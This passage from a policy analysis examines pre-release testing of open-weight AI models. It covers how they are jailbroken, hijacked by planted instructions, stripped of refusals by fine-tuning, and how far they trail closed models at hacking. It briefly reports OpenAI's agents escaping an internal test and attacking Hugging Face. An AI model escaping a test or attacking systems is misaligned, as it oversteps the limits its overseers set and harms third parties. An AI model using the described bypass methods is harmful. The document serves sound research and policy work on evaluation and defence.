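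The centre's published tests of Chinese models show how much an ordinary test can miss. Its September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It was also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

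TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the centre ran the weights locally rather than using a vendor's service, so the results reflect the models without any filters a host might add. The announcement is partly promotional, with Commerce Secretary Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the gaps are too large to dismiss as presentation.

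The two results matter to different people. Hijacking harms an honest business that runs the model as published and lets it read email from strangers, so a high rate is a good reason to avoid the model. The jailbreak figure measures how easily someone can misuse an unaltered copy. It is little help in judging the risk from a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals and could have done so even if DeepSeek had scored 8 percent.

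CAISI wrote in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks after the model's release, that users who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when evaluators used public jailbreaks. It never refused when they gave it ten exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without any malicious framing. CAISI wrote that its results are a lower bound because it tested misuse "through prompting alone". It did not test any model with its trained refusals removed, and it reported no further training.

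Removing the refusals would probably have changed GLM-5.2's hacking score very little, since the model didn't refuse the hacking exercises. Further training might have changed the score more.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The fullest public example of a worst-case test comes from a developer, OpenAI. Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make a nearly finished copy as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

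The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using a browser and command line.

The biology results show why testing only the published model isn't enough. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

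The researchers also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

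The training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the model improved by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

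OpenAI released the model after an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either subject, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card also reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology evaluations.

OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but it published enough detail for others to criticise the study, including a frank list of weaknesses. The hacking exercises contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that the company had removed from the training data. The researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

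The hacking result is also less reassuring now. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because its general skills were poor. For example, it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early. Developers have been working hard on those skills, and in 2026 the centre judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. A model with better general skills might gain much more from the same training.

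Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

### Safeguards that survive further training

Worst-case testing would matter less if developers could build safeguards that further training could not remove. Many defences train a finished model to refuse more firmly, and they have done badly in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They graded each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully helpful answer. They then looked for the most harmful version that kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its other abilities.

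Every model reached at least 0.74. The most effective of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but preliminary trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often claim that their defences hold against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack such defences, even the best last for only several hundred training steps, where a step is one round of corrections to the weights. One reason defences disappoint, according to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), is that they have to hold when the attacker trains for longer, and once the developer has published the weights, the attacker chooses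 how long to train. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a newer defence slows harmful training without preventing it. Under the strongest attacks, two older defences did about as badly as the newer one.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. To filter the data, they searched for suspicious keywords and, in one version, had a small language model check part of what the search found. This used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the removed material through 10,000 steps of further training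 on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

The researchers don't claim that this is enough. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two server chips, which an attacker could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars. Good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the public dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, so a model with web search might look up what it had never learned. An additional defence helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied texts.

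Newer results are encouraging, though researchers got them with small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments about medicine from training data instead of whole documents. Their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the subject, and the effect grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model with a billion weights to suppress medical knowledge while it learned everything else. An attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

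OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous texts and roughly halved several collections of biology data, yet the model did about as well in biology as its performance in other subjects would predict. This may be because halving a collection is much milder than removing it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the findings carry over to models that work with proteins instead of language.

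It is also unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, the only danger the June order's threshold covers. Repairing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. A developer that filtered out everything useful to attackers would probably have a poor programming assistant. For now, evaluators should assume that anyone who can run the weights will have access to any hacking ability in them.

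A developer has to filter the data before training the model, so a government test in the last month before release comes too late. Acting on the results by filtering the data would mean training the model again, at enormous expense. The order does let developers ask about a model during development, and an open-weight developer would have more reason than a closed one to ask early.

### What a useful government test would contain

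Evaluators can't do this work through an ordinary account, so they would need the weights themselves or supervised use of the developer's training system. They would test the model as the developer plans to publish it, mainly to protect honest users. These tests would cover hijacking and whether harmless fine-tuning, such as a company training the model on its own documents, accidentally weakens the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that it often does.

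Testers would then remove the model's refusals, add good tools and train it further in the dangerous subject, recording how much each improvement cost. To see why the cost matters, suppose the government's threshold is solving 60 out of 100 hacking tasks.

| Version of an invented model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| As the developer will publish it | 41 |
| Without refusals | 44 |
| After further training costing $10,000 | 52 |
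| After further training costing $1 million | 63 |

An ordinary test would put this model well below the threshold. The full set of results shows that a foreign intelligence service could raise it above the threshold with further training, while a small criminal gang probably could not. However, the gang could download the improved version if someone else paid for the training and published the weights.

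The evaluators should give existing open-weight models the same treatment as the new one, which OpenAI did not do. Otherwise they can't tell how much the new model adds. They should also report the absolute score because, as Wallace and colleagues warned, a series of releases could each add a little and together add a great deal.

A developer could make the test more informative by offering the model as a service for a few weeks before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. The evaluators should also record a digital fingerprint of the file they tested, so that anyone could check whether the developer published the same one. Outsiders could then repeat the government's tests, which they usually can't do with a closed model.

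OpenAI did not publish the cost of its study. If evaluators spent as much on computing as the attacker OpenAI imagined, one test would cost at least $1 million, a tenth of the centre's annual budget, before paying for staff and data. Evaluators could reuse some of the data to test later models. A thorough search would cost far more. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each kind of tampering, or about 360 training runs per model, which was affordable only because the models were small.

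A sensible compromise would start with a cheap screening, costing perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, that removed the model's refusals and added a little training. Only models that came near the threshold would need the full test. The government could also ask the developer to do the expensive training under supervision, but evaluators would then depend on the company to try hard to bring out its own model's dangerous capabilities. Thirty days would be tight in either case, and evaluators would need their exercises and training data ready before the model arrived.

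### What the test could not foresee

People who use the model years later may have better tools, data or training methods than the evaluators had. If the price of computing halved every two years, the million-dollar version in the example would cost $250,000 four years after release, and the original weights would still be in circulation.

People will also combine the model with others that don't exist yet. Public sites already host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a much smaller number of originals, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Nobody has to test an altered version before using it, and the original developer may not know it exists.

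Closed models also improve with better tools after release, but their developers can respond when that happens. For an open-weight model, a government can at best retest the published weights whenever methods improve and warn the people who may have to defend against the model.

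## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and does the exemption matter yet?

If no open-weight model is state of the art yet, the exemption changes nothing for now. That depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking, which several groups have tried to measure.

### What a lag in months means

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this using Artificial Analysis's general index of ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. That figure is the time open developers took to match an older closed model. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

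Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025 it put the average lag of the leading open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points for the May figure, so the gap may not have grown. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

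All these estimates measure the time between releases. They leave out the time developers spend using closed models internally before release, so the real lead is probably longer.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

The order's threshold concerns only hacking, where most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the main public study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 the same month. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an Epoch index of hacking benchmarks to compare GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models.

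| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
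| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 291 hacking tasks | Not specified | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | Not specified | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's headline range of four to seven months reflects GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. DeepSeek's model falls outside that range on the network attack.

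AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so they provide limited evidence of how close a model is to the frontier.

On the network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks to test on.

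The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Even so, the gap was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It drew no conclusions about abilities in other areas, such as biology.

Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would make up for unreliability, but not for a step the model can never complete.

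Lyptus measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can do, based on how long they take a person. For the leading models, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so by this measure they can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

The sources disagree about whether open models trail further in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, so the model looked two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch's figures show the opposite, a lag of four months overall and six or seven in hacking. The two organisations looked at different models and periods, but I would still be wary of reading much into a two-month difference, since the choice of tests can apparently produce one.

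Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93, according to CAISI. On the centre's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. The contrast is partly because the science questions are now too easy to separate strong models. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

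### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network attack, and confirmed this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If open-weight models trail by AISI's figure of four to seven months, the first one would complete the attack between August and November 2026. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, similarly warned in early June that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

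It happened slightly sooner. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A joint assessment by the British and American centres, dated 23 July and updated in August, reported that the model had completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

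The two governments assessed an open-weight model shortly before its weights were due to come out, without the August framework, which wasn't finished. They could do this because Moonshot offered the model through a hosted service first. However, the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a few hacking tests, and nothing obliged the company to wait for the results.

One success in ten, against Mythos Preview's three, is too small a difference to mean much, but other results show that Kimi K3 was not its equal:

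- Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best American models by the time of the joint assessment.
- On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month. The two rounds aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21 to 24 percent between them.
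- The most serious result on ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never managed it in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

Kimi K3 was still a large step for Moonshot. The company's November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model, particularly at hacking, NIST reported at the time.

GLM-5.3 may have come closer to Mythos Preview. In October, Lee and Barry ranked it as the best open-weight model at hacking, level with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", as Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it in *The Epoch Brief*. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. But GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called it capable of much of the coding work that companies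 pay Anthropic for. Counting back from the model's release therefore gives February at the latest, before the Mythos announcement.

An open-weight model had completed the same exercise by late July, but these measurements don't show that any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's broader hacking ability by the autumn.

### Why adding the lag gives only a rough date

Adding an average lag to a release date assumes that closed models improve at a steady pace and that open ones follow at a steady distance. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), according to a summary of Epoch's work on jc-aiwiki (2026). AISI warned that its result does not predict whether future open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

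If open models stay four to seven months behind the trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, an open model would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. This is much later than the simple sum gives, and the wide interval could move the estimate by several months in either direction.

Open developers' progress may also depend on what they can copy from closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, the copied data would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little about attacks, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

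If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones, which would be a substantial benefit. But the explanation depends on an accusation that the government hasn't proved in public, and it doesn't obviously apply to other Chinese developers. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. A developer can also train a model on hacking exercises without copying anyone.

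### What a month of early access can buy

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. The order's 30 days of government access come at the start of this period.

In the earlier example, a closed model reaches the government on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December. If a similar open-weight model appears four to seven months after the public release, it arrives between 1 April and 1 July.

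| Who has the closed model | From | Time before a similar open model appears |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 1 September | 7 to 10 months |
| Trusted partners | 1 October | 6 to 9 months |
| Everyone else | 1 December | 4 to 7 months |

Most of the preparation time comes from the lag between closed and open models, and only a small part from the 30 days. That month gives the government an early warning, which it can use to decide who should get the model first and what they should repair. The government would also learn something about future open models, since today's best closed model is a fair guide to what people will be able to download in half a year. Testing closed models therefore partly makes up for not testing open ones.

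The government and the partners have less time to prepare for misuse of the closed model itself. Someone who gets past its safeguards could use it in an attack on 1 December, three months after the government first saw it and two months after the partners did.

A warning is also useful only if it leads to repairs that reach ordinary users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software company that publishes a repair before it can deliver it may therefore help attackers, even those who have only an open model well behind the frontier. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to install fixes within hours,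 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For slower organisations, such as rural hospitals, several months' notice would help most if they used it to speed up their updates in general.

### When the exemption would begin to matter

The claim that the exemption changes nothing was correct in 2026 if "state of the art" means roughly equal to the best closed model. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in July, and GLM-5.3 was months behind in October. Closed developers have also kept improving their models, as shown by the performance of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest exercise.

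The answer changes if officials use a fixed level of ability.

| Where officials might set the threshold | Position of open-weight models by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best closed model of the day | Several months behind |
| Completing the simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3 did so in July |
| Mythos Preview's general hacking ability in April 2026 | Kimi K3 fell well short; GLM-5.3 was close at best |
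| Hacking ability comparable to GPT-6 Astra's | The NCSC expects open models to reach it during 2027 |

If the threshold were one completed network attack, the exemption would have mattered from the day the government finished the framework, because it would have excluded Kimi K3. The framework's reported limit to American models would also have excluded that model. If the threshold were Mythos Preview's level, the exemption would probably start to matter in 2027, though it could matter already if GLM-5.3 is better than its average score suggests.

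Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, based its forecast on AISI's more recent estimate that open-weight releases lag by four to six months. The forecast is subject to the same doubts as the calculation for Mythos Preview. Officials may also get little notice, because an open developer could make a jump in ability from one model to the next, like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, whereas Astra never failed in a completed run.

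A threshold that rises with the best model would delay when the exemption matters, perhaps indefinitely. If open models stay six months behind, none of them will ever reach the threshold, even though each can do more damage than the last. An open-weight model released in late 2027 might do everything that alarmed officials about Mythos and still be far behind the best models. Removing the exemption wouldn't get that model tested, because it would still fall below the threshold.

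This is why the lag is a poor measure of how dangerous open models already are. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had improved so much that there was little point in arguing over access to Mythos. He noted in his newsletter, Seriously Risky Business, that security researchers were getting better at using open models to find flaws, even though those models were weaker than the best closed ones. The Firefox results support this point. But a month later Kimi K3 failed completely at the hardest part of ExploitBench, which suggests that restricting Mythos still kept something valuable from attackers.

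Even under a rising threshold, the exemption could suddenly start to matter. Open models could catch up if the leading closed developers slowed down or held back their best work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A leading American developer could also end the lag immediately by publishing the weights of its newest model, since open models trail largely because the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private. The newly published model would be state of the art, and the exemption would be the only reason the framework didn't cover it.

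## Should open and closed releases be treated differently?

If a leading American developer decided to publish the weights of its newest model, the August framework, as reported, would not invite it to let the government test the model first. Arguments about whether that is sensible often run three questions together:

- Should the government restrict open-weight models, for example by banning them or requiring a licence to publish one?
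- Should somebody test them before release, perhaps because a law requires it?
- Should the government's existing voluntary offer of testing include them?

Someone who thinks it would be foolish to ban open-weight releases may still want the models tested first, and voluntary testing is easier to defend than a legal requirement.

### What the companies want, and what they sell

In July 2026, the loudest public argument was about whether to restrict open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come out, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging Washington not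 to prohibit open weights or impose "premature restrictions" on them. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. By early August it had 235, including OpenAI, which signed late, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of lobbying to hinder Chinese rivals that threaten its business. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he wanted a law requiring safety tests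 of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The letter does not mention government testing before release. On restriction, then, Amodei and the signatories agreed, and their real disagreement was about testing.

| Company | What it sells | Restrict open models? | Test them before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | No | Yes, by law, if they are capable enough |
| OpenAI | Closed models (it also publishes some weights) | No | Opposed required approvals in June, asked for mandatory evaluation in September |
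| Nvidia | Chips (it also publishes some weights) | No | Not addressed in the letter Huang promoted |
| Meta | Advertising and closed models (it also publishes some weights) | No | Early government access during training, but no fixed review period |

OpenAI changed its position quickly. In June, its chief executive urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund the Commerce Department's testing instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September, the company wanted mandatory national rules based on capability, with evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In between, OpenAI's own agents broke out of an internal test and attacked another company.

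Amodei repeated his request to Congress on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his plan, government agencies or licensed private bodies would run the tests, covering internal training as well as release. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as unenthusiastic.

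All of these companies would gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, so it does better if thousands of organisations run their own models than if a few laboratories run them all. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run other companies' models. Anthropic competes with cheap open models, and a testing law would restrict those rivals, although it would bind Anthropic too. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta's return to open weights may be partly an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it gives the company a political argument for government support.

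### Defenders, researchers and small firms

The best practical example in favour of open models came in July, when an attack by OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models limit cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a Reuters report. A safeguard that blocks an attacker's request can easily block a defender's, since both may ask for the same thing.

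The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database and whose blog post of July answers Amodei, extends this to people who maintain free software. If they are outside a laboratory's programme for trusted defenders, they can't find all their own security flaws, while determined attackers get access anyway or retrain an open model. (Redis, the company that sells the database, signed the industry letter.)

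Closed models can also hinder research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer's safety filters can make some experiments on a closed model impossible, and that developers regularly retire old models, so nobody can repeat a study that used one. The paper adds that a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending private records to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing among the professional uses worth protecting. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open weights are not enough for some research, which also needs the training data that most open-weight developers keep private.

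In November the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sells no models, defended open models mainly on these grounds of cost, flexibility and competition. Its essay also mentions the Hugging Face attack but wrongly blames Anthropic's Claude. The essay cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90 percent of closed models' performance. That is a good reason to value open models, but it also makes it harder to argue that they are harmless, because a model that is nearly as good as closed models at helping defenders find flaws is probably nearly as good at helping attackers find them.

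Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks defenders would win if everyone had a superhuman ability to hack. In the company's essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that if only one person had this ability, they could break into almost anything. If everybody had it, he argues, people would use it to harden every system and the world would be safer than it is today.

Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in an emergency programme like the one for Covid vaccines. Zuckerberg replies, in effect, that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that Meta should change its approach if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is workable for a closed model,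 but if the weights have already been published, the change would apply only to the next model.

Whether a model helps hackers or defenders more probably varies by organisation. A software company with a good security team can use a model to find flaws in its software before attackers do, but a rural hospital that is slow to install fixes may be attacked before it does.

All this is a strong argument against a ban, which would take tools away from defenders while criminals could simply ignore it. Amodei himself points out that the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because Hugging Face could have used a tested model just as well as an untested one.

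### Leaving the field to China

Chinese developers dominate the market for open-weight models, as AFP noted in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Some argue that if American rules slow American open models, businesses around the world will build on Chinese ones, and the United States will lose sales and influence. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk.

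Part of this argument applies to closed models too. A month's delay would hurt OpenAI's newest closed model in the same way, which is a reason to review both kinds quickly or review neither. Zuckerberg seems to agree, since his proposals cover all the leading laboratories.

The open-weight version of the argument has some merit. American open models were at best roughly level with the top Chinese ones, so a month's delay could put a new release behind a competitor instead of slightly ahead. But Meta launched its first Muse Spark model as a closed product in April 2026 and published no large open version until October, so it was evidently willing to wait six months for its own reasons. In his essay, Zuckerberg also blames other obstacles, chiefly limits on the data that American laboratories can train on and doubts about distillation.

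Government review also does not explain why the strongest American models are closed. In October Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta made its new model, Muse Wonder, proprietary while open models were, by every report, exempt from the framework.

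Amodei would respond to Chinese competition by ending sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. He considers it irrelevant whether a Chinese model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be a model that the Chinese military keeps secret. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work well and would need Beijing's agreement. That is a serious weakness in any American testing law, because if evaluators find a dangerous ability in an American model and delay its release, a Chinese model with the same ability could be available to download soon afterwards. The delay would still give defenders some extra time, though less than its supporters might hope.

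### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

American courts have applied the First Amendment's protection of free speech to computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, another appeals court had struck down a rule requiring people to get a licence before publishing encryption code on the internet. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but never issued a replacement. A requirement to get official permission before publishing is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with great suspicion.

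A developer that uploads weights can argue that it is doing what those programmers did. Scientists study weights to learn how models work, so the weights communicate something. Kapoor and colleagues also write that the developer of a closed model decides alone which outputs to allow, whereas anyone can change an open model. That benefit of openness resembles a free-speech value, though they don't present it as a constitutional argument. The Cato essay likewise expresses concern about a government able to interfere with access to information.

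Free-speech protection is harder to claim for model weights because people run them, and hardly anybody reads a file of several hundred billion numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A government worried about hacking would make the same argument about weights. It is unclear how courts would rule, but a developer who published a scientific paper with its model would have a better case for the paper than for the model.

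The argument is strongest against a ban or a licensing scheme. It would be weaker against a law that required a test but gave officials no power to stop the release. It has almost no force against a voluntary offer, unless officials use threats to make the offer hard to refuse. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech, so a developer that held back its weights after a threat might have a claim.

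### How much risk does one more open model add?

Open models would need little scrutiny if they gave criminals nothing new. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging this by marginal risk, which they define as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The team of 25 included people at Princeton and Stanford as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies with a stake in openness.

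*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk added by releasing a model's weights. An analyst names the threat, estimates how large the risk would be without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of what releasing the weights adds, judges how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

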